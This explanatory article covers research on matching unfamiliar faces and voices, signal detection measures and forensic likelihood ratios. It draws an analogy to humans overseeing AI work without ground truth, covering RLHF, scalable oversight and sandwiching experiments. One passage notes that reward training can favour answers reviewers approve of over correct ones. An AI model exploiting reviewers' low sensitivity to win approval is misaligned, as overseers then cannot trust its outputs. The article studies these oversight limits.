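# Human verification without a reference: what face and voice matching shows about overseeing AI

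## What does it mean to verify something without a reference?

Unfamiliar face matching means deciding whether two images, or an image and a live person, show the same person when the viewer does not know them. Officers do it at passport control, and shop staff do it when they check a customer's age. It is harder than it looks. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) reports that the average person gets between 60% and 90% right in laboratory tests, where guessing would usually give 50%. Researchers who work on AI oversight have a related worry, because people now have to judge the work of AI systems in subjects they do not know, without an answer key. Both are cases of verification without a reference, where a reference is anything outside the item itself that a checker can test it against.

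An officer at a passport desk compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Modern passports are hard to tamper with, so an impostor may prefer to travel on the genuine passport of somebody who looks similar, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018). Because that passport is genuine, the officer can detect the impostor only by noticing that the two faces belong to different people.

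The officer has a comparison sample, meaning one trusted example to set beside the item, in the passport photograph. But the officer lacks knowledge of variation, which means knowing how the same person or thing can differ from one occasion to the next. Suppose the traveller's face looks thinner than the one in the photograph. The traveller's brother would know at once whether this face ever looks like that, while the officer can only guess. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* (Bindemann and Hole, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants had to find a target person in a set of 30 faces. With one photograph of the target they were right 50% of the time, and with six photographs about 90%. The improvement did not carry over to other faces, because each face varies in its own way. An officer who studies one traveller closely therefore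 learns rather little about the next.

The officer also lacks ground truth, which is the correct answer, established independently of the checker's judgement. Someone else may know that answer, as an impostor does. Feedback is separate from ground truth. It means being told, after deciding, whether the decision was right. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) note in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers rarely get any. The little they get is probably skewed, because a genuine traveller who is turned away will complain and an impostor who gets through will not.

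A checker can have any one of these without the others. A mother who hears her son on the phone has years of knowledge of how he sounds when he is tired or has a cold, but she has no recording to compare with the voice and nobody to confirm that it is him. A clerk marking a multiple-choice exam in a language he cannot read has ground truth in the answer key and needs nothing else. A trainee who guesses, and hears "right" or "wrong" after each guess, starts with only feedback. The passport officer has the comparison sample. So a checker "without a reference" usually has something to go on, but lacks the kind of reference that would settle the question.

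### Counting the mistakes that nobody notices

At a real border, nobody can count the impostors who got through. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, note that the true scale of the problem is unknown, partly because border records of arrivals are incomplete. Experiments help because the experimenter builds the pairs and so knows the correct answers, which the participant does not.

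White and colleagues ran such an experiment inside the Sydney passport office on normal working days. Thirty officers sat at desks while 34 students walked up to them in turn, each carrying a numbered card. When the officer typed in the number, a laptop showed, for ten seconds, either the student's own photograph or that of a similar-looking student. The students could not see the screen and did not know which photograph was showing, so they could not give away a false one by seeming nervous. The researchers knew which photographs were false, so they could count how many the officers accepted.

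The task was easier than many real checks because the photographs were only days old and the lookalikes came from a small, varied group of students. But students presented false photographs as often as valid ones, a higher rate of impostors than any working officer meets.

Most matching tests are simpler and run on a screen. Carragher and Hancock used one with 80 pairs of photographs, half of which show the same person twice. Participants answer "same" or "different", say how sure they are, and take as long as they like. Like the officer, they have a comparison sample for every face and no other reference.

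### Sensitivity and criterion

Two rates describe a participant's answers. The correct acceptance rate, which psychologists often call the hit rate, is the share of true matches that the participant calls "same". The false acceptance rate, often called the false-alarm rate, is the share of mismatches that the participant calls "same". At a border, this is the share of impostors who get in. Subtracting the two rates from 100% gives the false rejection rate and the correct rejection rate, respectively.

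Signal detection theory is the standard way to interpret this pair of numbers. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) explains how it applies to faces. Each pair of faces gives the viewer an impression of similarity, and the viewer says "same" if that impression exceeds an internal threshold. True matches produce stronger impressions on average, but some people photograph badly and some strangers look alike, so the impressions from matches and non-matches overlap, and the viewer makes mistakes in that overlap.

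Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from matches and the average impression from mismatches, in units of standard deviation. It measures how well a judge separates the two kinds of case, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The criterion is the threshold of evidence the judge requires before saying "same". A judge who lowers the criterion will accept more true matches but also more impostors, so reducing both kinds of error at once requires better sensitivity.

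Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Write H for the correct acceptance rate and F for the false acceptance rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The second measure, c, is the position of the criterion. It is zero for a judge who favours neither answer, negative for one who leans towards "same" and positive for one who leans towards "different".

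Suppose an officer accepts 90% of true matches and 20% of mismatches. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, the officer's sensitivity, d′, is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The criterion is −(1.28 − 0.84)/2 = −0.22, a slight leaning towards "same". If we showed this officer one true match and one mismatch together and asked which was the match, the theory predicts a right answer about 93% of the time. A judge with a d′ of zero would be right half the time.

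Why not simply report the percentage of correct answers? Compare the officer, as judge A, with two other invented judges.

| Judge | True matches accepted | Mismatches accepted | Correct, if half the pairs match | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 85% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| C | 99% | 29% | 85% | 2.88 | −0.89 |

A, B and C all score 85%. In a test of 100 pairs, A rejects 5 genuine people and accepts 10 impostors, while B rejects 10 genuine people and accepts 5 impostors. A and B are equally good at telling faces apart, but their errors lean in opposite directions. C is better at it than either, but the score doesn't show this because C leans strongly towards answering "same" and so accepts more impostors than A or B would.

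The percentage of correct decisions also depends on the mix of cases. If A and B check 1,000 travellers, 10 of them impostors, with the same error rates as before, A lets in 2 impostors and stops 99 genuine travellers, while B lets in 1 and stops 198. A is now right about 90% of the time and B about 80%, though neither has become better or worse at the task. An officer who let everyone through would be right 99% of the time.

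Real judges do differ in this way. In *Contributions of face processing, social anhedonia and mentalizing* (2022), participants in a face-matching test were right on 65% of the "same" pairs and 83% of the "different" pairs, and those who did better on one kind tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.53). The correlation was nearly the same in an earlier, larger dataset. This is what we would expect if people vary a good deal in where they set the criterion.

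Which error is more common can also depend on the materials. When comparing photographs with live students, the Sydney officers accepted 14% of false photographs and rejected 6% of valid ones. In a later test with pairs of photographs, many taken years apart, officers and a comparison group of students mostly made the opposite error, judging that two photographs of the same person showed different people. White and colleagues suggest this is because an old photograph looks less like its owner as time passes, without looking more like anyone else.

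The two faults need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues reading the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because they had different criteria, which more skill at reading X-rays would not have fixed. Radiologists were later instructed to go through all the images with a low criterion for calling something suspicious, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high criterion.

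The number d′ is independent of the judge's leaning only if both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread. Experimenters cannot check this from yes-or-no answers alone, but they can check the spread if they collect confidence ratings. Many who do report a related measure, the area under the curve, which typically runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination. Short tests are also a problem, because a perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence that the judge is perfect. If a judge accepts all of 20 true matches, the z for that rate is infinite, so analysts commonly replace the 100% with 19.5 out of 20, or 97.5%.

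### Scalable oversight

A person who reviews an AI system's work has the same two rates: the share of sound work they accept and the share of faulty work they accept. Developers depend heavily on such reviewers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the predictions are based on human approval rather than ground truth, so training can favour answers that people like over answers that are good. A wrong answer can still win approval if it pushes the reviewer's impression past the criterion, and a reviewer with low sensitivity will often reward right and wrong answers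 alike.

Evaluation has the same weakness. Human ratings inform benchmark scores and decisions about whether to release a model, but in the data behind *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), ratings of identical content spanned the whole scale.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, reliably judge the work of more capable AI systems. The term's meaning has shifted a little since researchers introduced it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats the problem as a shortage of time. The best judgment of an office-cleaning agent might come from a user who had spent hours inspecting the result, but nobody can do that for every training example, so developers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and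 colleagues, 2022) focuses on ability instead, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets these definitions side by side and argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. That order may be right, but a shortage of reviewers is a different problem from a shortage of understanding. More staff at a passport desk would shorten the queue, but they still wouldn't know how a given stranger's face varies.

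The shortage of ability is the one that resembles face matching. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes it in terms of ground truth in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Developers can find and fix a fault when a person can read a record of what the system did and see whether something is wrong, but they lose this means of correction when the work is too complex for the reader or the faults are too subtle. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues call the result a potential "dependency trap" in *Confirmation bias* (2025). People most want help from AI where human judgement is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgement to know whether the help is any good.

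Researchers can study this much as psychologists study faces. Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. They choose a task at which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model, without help from the experts or a sure way to tell whether any particular decision is correct. The experts only score the results at the end, and an existing set of correct answers can take their place.

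That has the basic structure of a matching experiment, in which the experimenter knows the correct answer and the participant has no access to it. But in face matching, somebody always knows whose face is in the passport. When AI work goes beyond the best experts, there may be nobody who knows the correct answer, and researchers have to generalize from the cases they can score to the ones they can't.

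## Why are unfamiliar faces so much harder to match than familiar ones?

Most people can recognise a friend or a film star in a very poor photograph, but they often make mistakes with good photographs of strangers. The Stirling Famous Face Matching Task measures this gap by showing celebrities in half of its pairs and little-known models in the other half. *Identity in the spotlight* (Searston and Carragher, 2026) reports that participants average 87% on the celebrities and 70% on the models. The two halves use different people, but a facial recognition algorithm gave them similar scores, which suggests that they are about equally difficult. Few participants will have known every celebrity, so the real advantage of knowing a face is probably larger.

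### How often people get strangers wrong

Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, showed viewers a video still of a young man and asked them to pick him out of ten photographs or say he was absent. In the easiest version, all the faces looked straight ahead in good light. All the pictures were taken on the same day, so nobody's hair or weight had changed, but the still and the photographs came from different cameras. The man was among the ten in half of the trials, and viewers could take as long as they liked. They answered correctly about 70% of the time, whether he was there or not.

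Viewers still made many mistakes when the task was made easier by always including the man among the ten photographs. In a later study of this kind, viewers picked the right photograph about 80% of the time. Letting viewers replay a short video clip of him as often as they wanted improved their accuracy only slightly. Bruce and colleagues also found that viewers relied mainly on the outer parts of the face, such as the hair, which are easy to change.

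Megreya and Burton's *Matching Faces to Photographs* (2008) tested whether a living person is easier to match than a picture, using 36 young men at an Egyptian university. Each man stood beside a screen showing ten photographs, and student viewers decided whether he was one of the ten. They were right 67% of the time, the same as viewers who saw a still picture of him instead. With the man present, the average viewer chose someone else's photograph in 3 of the 18 trials that included his. Another group saw each man for 30 seconds, then saw the ten photographs five seconds after he left. This group scored 71%, so the difficulty cannot lie mainly in remembering the face.

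Megreya and Burton then reduced the ten photographs to one, as at a passport desk. Viewers were right 83% of the time with a live man and 84% with a picture of him. With the live man, they accepted 89% of true matches and 23% of mismatches, compared with 85% and 16% for pictures. Signal detection formulas applied to these averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 in both cases, but response bias (c) moves from about zero for pictures to −0.26 for the live man. Seeing the man in person made viewers more willing to say "same" but no better at distinguishing matches from mismatches.

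In 1997 the psychologists Kemp, Towell and Pike tested how well supermarket cashiers could match shoppers to small photographs on credit cards. They sent 44 students to buy goods with the cards. Some cards had a recent picture of the student, some had a picture in which the student looked different, and others showed another person, who might or might not resemble the student. Times Higher Education reported that the cashiers accepted half of the fraudulent cards and turned down many genuine ones. Megreya and Burton, describing the same experiment, report that cashiers accepted between 34% and 64% of the fraudulent cards, depending on how much the person in the photograph looked like the shopper. All six cashiers were highly experienced, but with so few of them the exact percentages deserve little weight.

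Burton, White and McNeill (2010) tested larger samples with a standard test, described in *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*. They photographed 304 volunteers with two cameras, about 15 minutes apart, in the same pose and with neutral expressions. They then made 168 pairs, half showing one person twice and half showing two people who looked alike. The 300 people who took the test averaged 89.9% correct, and half of them made at least 13 mistakes. A new group of 194 people took a short version containing only the 40 pairs that people most often got wrong. They averaged 81.3%, with scores from 51%, about what guessing would give, to 100%.

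*GFMT2* (White, Guilbert and Varela, 2022) introduced a harder successor to the Glasgow Face Matching Test by adding changes in head angle, expression and distance from the camera. Carragher and Hancock give a range of 60% to 90% for average accuracy on such tests, which vary widely in difficulty. Accuracy on the full Glasgow test is at the top of that range, while accuracy on the short form of the Kent Face Matching Test is near the bottom, at 66%. These figures don't measure the error rate at a real border or till, because researchers often choose confusing pairs on purpose.

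People are also inconsistent. Carragher and Hancock describe a study in which participants took the same 200-pair test on three consecutive days. They scored about 90% each day, but they got only 75% to 80% of the pairs right on all three days, so they got some pairs right on one day and wrong on another. We would expect this if many pairs fall close to a viewer's criterion, where a small change in impression can change the answer.

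### Forty photographs of two women

The Glasgow test uses photographs of each person that are as alike as possible. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) studied photographs that vary as much as they do in ordinary life. They searched the internet for Chantal Janzen and Bridget Maasland, two celebrities in the Netherlands, and kept the first 20 pictures of each that were large enough, roughly front-facing and unobstructed. They printed the 40 pictures in greyscale on small cards and shuffled them.

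Twenty British students, who did not know either woman, then sorted the cards, aiming to put all the photographs of each person in one pile. Nobody told them how many people there were. They could make as many piles and take as long as they liked.

The correct answer was two piles, one for each woman. The students made a median of 7.5 piles, and the most common answer was nine. None made fewer than three, and one made 16. Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew the women then sorted the same cards. Their median was two piles, and almost all of them sorted the cards perfectly. The photographs were therefore good enough for people who already knew the women to identify them.

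Nearly all the British students' mistakes came from splitting each woman into several people. They rarely put the two women in the same pile, making fewer than one such error each on average, and these errors were about as rare among the Dutch. We should be a little careful here, because someone who makes many small piles has fewer chances to mix two people up. Still, the students' main difficulty was seeing that two different-looking photographs showed the same woman, whereas researchers had mostly treated face recognition as a problem of telling people apart.

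Two photographs of the same person can differ because her expression, skin or weight has changed, or because the lighting or camera is different. A stranger may be unable to tell whether her jaw is wider or only looks wider because of the lens. Jenkins and colleagues describe this as the problem of separating changes in the image from changes in the face. The changes can be large. In another of their experiments, attractiveness varied more between photographs of the same person than between people.

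Jenkins and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed this. The first is that we recognise the people we know so easily that we hardly notice how much their appearance changes. The second is that we seldom find out when we are wrong about strangers. If you pass a woman in the street on Monday and fail to recognise her on Thursday, you assume that you have seen two women.

The splitting errors and the supermarket cashiers' acceptance of so many false photographs both come from not knowing how far a particular face can vary. The errors went in opposite directions because the materials differed. Jenkins and colleagues used whatever pictures of two celebrities came up, whereas an impostor would look for a lookalike. The Sydney passport officers' errors also changed direction with the materials.

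### What viewers could do once they knew there were two people

Andrews, Jenkins and colleagues (*Telling faces together*, 2015) had 40 students in Aberdeen repeat the sorting task with photographs of the same two women. Half of the students received the original instructions and made an average of 6.8 piles. The researchers told the other half that the photographs showed two people, and ten of these 20 sorted all the cards perfectly. Most of the rest made few mistakes, although one put 11 cards in the wrong pile.

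These students knew the women's faces no better than the others did. They had one fact about the whole set, which did not identify any single card, but it was enough for half of them to reach an answer that no British student had reached in the earlier study. The photographs must already have contained the evidence they needed, and a true fact about the structure of the problem let them use it. The result also removes most of the doubt about the mixing errors, because students who had to make two large piles had many chances to confuse the women, and most still kept them apart.

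Knowing that there were two people probably helped the students because it changed what they had to decide. A student who does not know the number of people has to decide whether a card is similar enough to a pile to belong there, which requires some idea of how much one face can vary. Once told that there are two, the student can instead decide which of the two women the card resembles more. Signal detection theory predicts that this kind of choice is easier, as it was for the imaginary officer who saw a match and a mismatch together.

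Knowing how many people are pictured may help less in other tasks. When Bruce and colleagues' viewers knew that the man was always among the ten photographs, they still made many errors. However, they had only one picture of each of ten candidates, while the Aberdeen students had 20 pictures of each of two women and could link two very different photographs through a third that resembled both. The sorting studies used only two women, and a pair of lookalikes would presumably have caused more confusion even for students who knew the number. The number also has to be correct. If the cards had shown three women, a student who trusted the number two would have had to put photographs of different women in the same pile.

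A passport officer has no equivalent fact, because the officer has to decide whether the traveller and the person in the photograph are one person or two.

### Learning how one face varies

According to the leading account, a face becomes familiar when a viewer learns how its appearance varies. Ritchie and Burton (2017), in *Learning faces from variability*, describe this knowledge as experience of the range of images that could show one person. A viewer with that experience can judge whether a new photograph falls inside the range, while someone who doesn't know the face can only judge whether two images look similar enough.

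Several findings support the idea that we treat unfamiliar faces largely as pictures. In a memory experiment from 1982, viewers recognised about 90% of faces when they saw the same photograph again, but only 60% when they saw a different photograph of the same person. Megreya and Burton report that, in their earlier work, people who were good at matching familiar faces were not especially good at matching unfamiliar ones. The best predictor of skill with unfamiliar faces was skill at matching upside-down faces, even familiar ones. Burton and colleagues found that scores on the Glasgow test correlated more strongly with finding an identical line drawing of an everyday object (0.42) than with remembering faces (0.29). These correlations are modest, and the memory test was so hard that it may have understated the link with face memory.

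Another experiment by Jenkins and colleagues adds to the evidence that familiarity widens the range of pictures a viewer accepts. They collected 12 photographs of each of 40 British celebrities and asked 20 students to rate how good a likeness each one was. Ratings varied between photographs of the same celebrity. Celebrities known to more of the students got higher ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.95, even though students rated only the people they knew. Jenkins and colleagues take this to mean that the more often we see a face, the more pictures of it look right to us. Photographs that met the rules for passports scored slightly lower for likeness than photographs that broke them (3.9 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale).

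However, the researchers could only observe fame, and celebrities differ in many other ways. Ritchie and Burton ran a better test of the idea by controlling what people saw. Their British participants learned the faces of Australian celebrities they didn't know. They saw ten photographs of each celebrity, for five seconds each, with the name above. Half of the celebrities appeared in varied pictures from an internet search. The other half appeared in stills from a single video interview, where the pose and expression changed but the age, hairstyle and lighting mostly stayed the same.

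The participants then saw a name followed by a new photograph and decided whether the two went together. They were more accurate for the people they had learned from varied pictures. To check whether this was simply because the new photographs looked more like the varied ones, Ritchie and Burton tested another group with new stills from the interviews, which should have favoured the faces learned from interviews. These participants answered faster for those faces, but they were no more accurate than for the faces learned from varied photographs, even though they had not seen those people in interview stills before.

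In a third experiment, 30 students learned ten faces in the same way and then did a matching test with new photographs. The varied pictures improved their accuracy, but ten stills from one interview gave no reliable improvement over never having seen the person before. The number of pictures was the same, so the improvement came from their variety.

The students became better at accepting a new photograph of somebody they had learned, but no better at noticing that a photograph showed somebody else. Ritchie and Burton point out that the students did not start accepting everything, so a lower threshold for saying "same person" does not fully explain the improvement. Other researchers have found that people improve on both same-person and different-person pairs as faces become more familiar, and improving on both may take longer exposure. For an officer whose main worry is impostors, a short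 course of varied photographs might therefore first reduce the less dangerous error, which is rejecting a genuine match.

People can also learn a face without trying. Andrews and colleagues gave 36 students the sorting task, which took about seven and a half minutes. They then surprised the students with a matching test on new photographs. Another 18 students took only the matching test. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

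| Group | The two women from the sorting task | Two other women |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted, knowing there were two people | 86% | 76% |
| Sorted without knowing the number | 81% | 73% |
| Did not sort | 75% | 73% |

The students who knew there were two people did reliably better on the women they had sorted than students who had not sorted at all. The difference between the two sorting groups could easily be chance, with 18 students in each, so it doesn't show that putting all the photographs of a woman together teaches her face better than splitting them into several piles. Sorting photographs of two women did not make students reliably better at matching photographs of two other women, which is what the account predicts if each face varies in its own way.

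### Matching faces from fragments

If we match strangers by comparing pictures, an obvious method is to compare eyes with eyes and mouth with mouth. Searston and Carragher made this impossible. They cut a small circle out of each quarter of the face in the Stirling test's pairs of photographs. Participants saw four circles laid out as one face, three from one photograph and the fourth from the other, and had to decide whether the fourth showed the same person as the other three. No part of the face appeared twice, so a viewer might have to compare an eyebrow and hairline with the opposite side of the face and a chin.

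The researchers ran three versions of the task, each with different participants. Half of the pairs in each version showed the same person, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Arrangement of the circles | Participants | Unfamiliar faces correct | Famous faces correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, each in its proper place | 97 | 54.1% | 57.0% |
| Upright, three of them shuffled | 124 | 55.5% | 53.1% |
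| In place, but upside down | 125 | 58.7% | 50.2% |

People matched unfamiliar faces slightly better than chance in every arrangement, even though they had no matching features to compare. Searston and Carragher suggest that participants used information spread across the whole face, such as skin texture or colouring. The researchers got the idea for the task from fingerprint experiments, in which people could judge better than chance whether prints from different fingers came from the same hand.

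This complicates the picture-comparison account but does not overturn it. Comparing images evidently involves more than checking one feature against its counterpart. However, Searston and Carragher themselves raise a less interesting explanation. Faces are roughly symmetrical, so a viewer could compare a left eye with a right eye. In an older study, people could match the left half of a face to the right half, but did no better than chance at matching a top half to a bottom half. Fingerprints lack this symmetry, which is a reason to think symmetry is not the whole explanation, but nobody has yet separated the two explanations for faces.

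The results for famous faces fit the idea of learned variation fairly well. Knowing a celebrity improved matching by 17 percentage points with whole photographs but by only 3 with upright fragments. It didn't help when the circles were out of place, and it seemed to make matching worse when the image was upside down. The pattern was much the same when the researchers looked at which celebrities each participant could recognise. We learn how a face varies by seeing it whole and upright, so that knowledge may be of little use when we see the face differently. Searston and Carragher speculate that a glimpse of a known face may even trigger the usual process of recognition, which then fails and interferes with matching.

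Another long-standing theory, that we recognise a familiar face by taking in its features and their arrangement as a single whole, makes the same prediction, because shuffling or inverting the circles would disrupt that too. Searston and Carragher accept that they cannot tell from their experiments which theory is right. Other evidence counts against the idea that exact spacing matters. People sort unfamiliar faces just as well when the photographs are stretched, which changes the distances between features, but worse when light and dark are reversed, which does not change them.

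Scores on the fragments were also low, with d′ between 0.23 and 0.47 for unfamiliar faces, compared with 2.91 for whole faces on the full Glasgow test. Inverting whole faces reliably makes matching worse, for strangers as well as for people we know, so the fact that inverted fragments gave the best score is not a reason to check passport photos upside down.

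## Are unfamiliar voices easier to match than faces?

There is no good evidence that unfamiliar voices are easier to match than faces. Average scores for matching strangers' voices range from about 60% to 89%, similar to those for faces, and depend heavily on how much each speaker's voice varies between recordings.

People use a higher, sing-song voice with babies, articulate more carefully for elderly people, and sound different when they read aloud or get upset, as Stevenage, Singh and Dixey (2023) describe in *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*. Ageing and smoking change a voice more slowly. Recording also changes how a voice sounds, because a telephone line cuts out part of the sound and a bare room adds echoes. A listener who hears two different-sounding clips has to work out whether they come from two speakers or from one speaker whose mood, task or recording conditions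 changed.

Psychologists test how well people match unfamiliar voices in the same two ways as with faces. In a matching test, listeners hear two clips and say whether the speaker is the same. In a sorting test, they drag clips into groups on a screen, with one group for each speaker they think they hear.

### Walter White and Hank Schrader

Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues (2021), in *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, used both tests with the voices of two characters from the television series *Breaking Bad*. They took 15 calm clips of each man, each one to four seconds long, and 15 in which he shouted, growled or was otherwise expressive. For the matching test, they recruited 59 people who had watched at least one season and 62 who had never seen the programme. Each person heard 145 pairs, all calm or all expressive, and could not replay them. In about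 half of the pairs, both clips came from the same speaker.

| Speech | Listeners | Correct overall | Correct on same-speaker pairs | Correct on different-speaker pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Familiar | 81.2% | 72.5% | 89.9% | 1.87 | +0.34 |
| Calm | Unfamiliar | 68.8% | 57.0% | 80.6% | 1.04 | +0.34 |
| Expressive | Familiar | 71.6% | 69.4% | 73.6% | 1.14 | +0.06 |
| Expressive | Unfamiliar | 59.6% | 52.4% | 66.3% | 0.48 | +0.18 |

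The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the group averages, so they are approximate.

Unfamiliar listeners could hear some of the difference between speakers, even though they were right on only 52% to 57% of same-speaker pairs, which looks like guessing. With calm speech, they said "same" to 57% of the true matches and only 19% of the mismatches, whereas someone guessing would say "same" equally often to both. Their low score on true matches came from modest sensitivity combined with a tendency to answer "different". With the same sensitivity and no such tendency, they would have got about 70% of both kinds right, and their overall score would hardly have changed.

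Familiar listeners had the same leaning with calm speech, so their advantage from watching the programme was in sensitivity. Most of that advantage disappeared with expressive speech. Familiar listeners were about as sensitive to shouted and growled clips as unfamiliar listeners were to calm ones.

Lavan and colleagues also measured how similar the clips in each pair were by comparing how much energy they had at each pitch. Clips of one man were more alike on average than clips of two men, but the measurements overlapped a great deal. Listeners said "same" more often when the clips were more alike, and this was equally true of fans and strangers, so the fans must have used something else as well. They may have recognised the men, or noticed features that the measurement left out, such as how fast each man talks.

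For the sorting test, Lavan and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that used the same clips and let people replay and move them as often as they liked. The right answer was two groups. Strangers made a median of nine groups whether the speech was calm or expressive, while fans made three with calm speech and two with expressive speech. Stevenage, Singh and Dixey describe the same experiment but give the strangers' median for calm clips as six, which is still three times the correct number. Some fans also made as many as nine groups. As with photographs, the main error was splitting one person's clips into several groups.

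### When strangers sound alike

Listeners also make errors other than splitting. In *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, Stevenage, Symons and colleagues (2019) recorded three women who taught psychology at a British university as they read a children's story, *Mr Tickle*. Twenty listeners who knew the women as teachers or colleagues, and 23 who did not know them, then sorted 52 short clips from the readings.

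Listeners who knew the women made 3.2 groups on average, and 11 of the 20 sorted every clip correctly. Listeners who didn't know them made 6.9 groups on average, ranging from 2 to 18, and none sorted every clip correctly. They also put an average of ten clips into a group that belonged mainly to another woman, compared with one clip for the familiar listeners. Such mixing errors were rare in the earlier sorting studies with faces and voices.

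The choice of speakers probably explains much of the difference. Two of the three women differed reliably on only one of ten acoustic measurements, and strangers mixed those two up most often. The card-sorting experiments had no comparable lookalikes. The familiar listeners also had some help. Everyone first rated how well they knew 18 members of staff, including these three, so anyone who knew the women had a shortlist of possible speakers in mind.

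### Where familiar listeners fail

Professional impersonators give familiar listeners a harder test. Stevenage and colleagues collected impersonations of 12 celebrities whose voices were known to all 54 of their student participants. The students did better than chance in three different tests, but some impersonators fooled most of them:

- When students heard the celebrity and the impersonator and had to say "same" or "different", most said "same" for two of the 12 celebrities.
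- When they heard one clip and had to say whether it was the named celebrity, most accepted the impersonator for four of the 12.
- When they heard both voices and had to pick the real celebrity, most picked the impersonator for one of the 12.

Students made the most mistakes when they relied on memory alone. A comparison sample may therefore help even a listener who knows the voice. However, the students may also have done better with two voices because choosing between them is an easier decision, or because everyone did that test last.

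The impersonators succeeded without copying the celebrities exactly. On a combined set of acoustic measurements, only five of the 12 impersonations were closer to the celebrity's voice than another celebrity's voice was, when the two celebrities were of the same sex and similar in age and accent. Several impersonators exaggerated features such as pitch. People tend to remember a voice's pitch as more extreme than it was, so a caricature may fit the memory well. In an older experiment, listeners rated impersonations as more similar to the target when the impersonator had just heard a recording, but more often mistook the ones done from memory for the real person. The choice of topic can help too, and these impersonators kept to subjects typical of their targets.

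Singing tests the opposite ability, recognising one person from two very different sounds. Stevenage and colleagues gave students 12 singing clips and 15 speaking clips and asked them to pair those from the same person. The students did much better with celebrities than with strangers, whose voices they matched only slightly better than chance. For one of the unfamiliar singers, no student found the matching speaking voice.

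When both clips were speech, however, the students paired strangers more accurately than celebrities. They even paired some male celebrities with female ones, which they never did with strangers. Stevenage and colleagues suggest that people who know how much a voice can vary may tolerate too much variation and accept a different person's voice as the same. That is possible, but the strangers' clips probably varied little, and the two tests used different speakers. If familiarity generally made people too tolerant, the *Breaking Bad* fans should also have leaned more towards "same" than listeners who didn't know the show, but with calm speech they did not.

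### Can a judge trust her own ears?

Courts often ask judges and juries to compare voices. The High Court of Australia has described recognising a speaker by voice as "a commonplace of human experience", and in 2013 a United States court refused to admit an expert because it thought the jury could compare the voices itself. Common-law countries admit expert evidence only if it can help the court decide something it could not decide as well unaided, so it matters whether an expert's system is more accurate than a judge.

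Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, tested this with 61 pairs of recordings of Australian men. In 31 pairs, both recordings were of the same man. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds. One recording in each pair imitated a noisy landline call and the other an interview in an echoing room with a ventilation fan, as in a real case. The 169 listeners were 53 Australians, 61 North Americans and 55 Spanish speakers. All had degrees, as a judge would, and could replay the recordings as often as they wanted.

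Listeners did not simply answer "same" or "different". They had to give a likelihood ratio, which is also what the forensic system returns:

LR = P(recordings | same speaker) / P(recordings | different speakers)

The numerator is the probability of the sounds on the two recordings if one man made both. The denominator is their probability if they came from two different men in the relevant population, here adult male speakers of Australian English. The denominator matters because two recordings may be alike only in ways that most Australian men are alike. A ratio above 1 supports "same speaker", a ratio below 1 supports "different speakers", and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

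To find the probability that the defendant is the speaker, a court has to multiply the likelihood ratio by the odds from the other evidence, so a ratio of 100 does not by itself mean a probability of 99%. Suppose that any of 1,001 men could have made a call, and no other evidence points to one of them. The odds against the defendant being the caller are then 1,000 to 1. A ratio of 100 reduces them to 10 to 1 against, which is a probability of about 9% that he made the call. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same ratio would raise the probability to 99%.

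The system first uses a neural network to turn each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Statistical models then compare the two lists and produce a score. Finally, a calibration step converts the score into a likelihood ratio, using many other pairs of recordings whose speakers the researchers know. The researchers left the speakers under test out of this calibration, so the system was not specially tuned to their voices. Its advantage was a large set of labelled examples of how voices differ under these recording conditions.

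Basu and colleagues scored both the system and the listeners with a measure called Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 1 scores exactly 1. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If one man made both recordings, an answer of 100 scores about 0.01 and an answer of 1/100 scores about 6.7.

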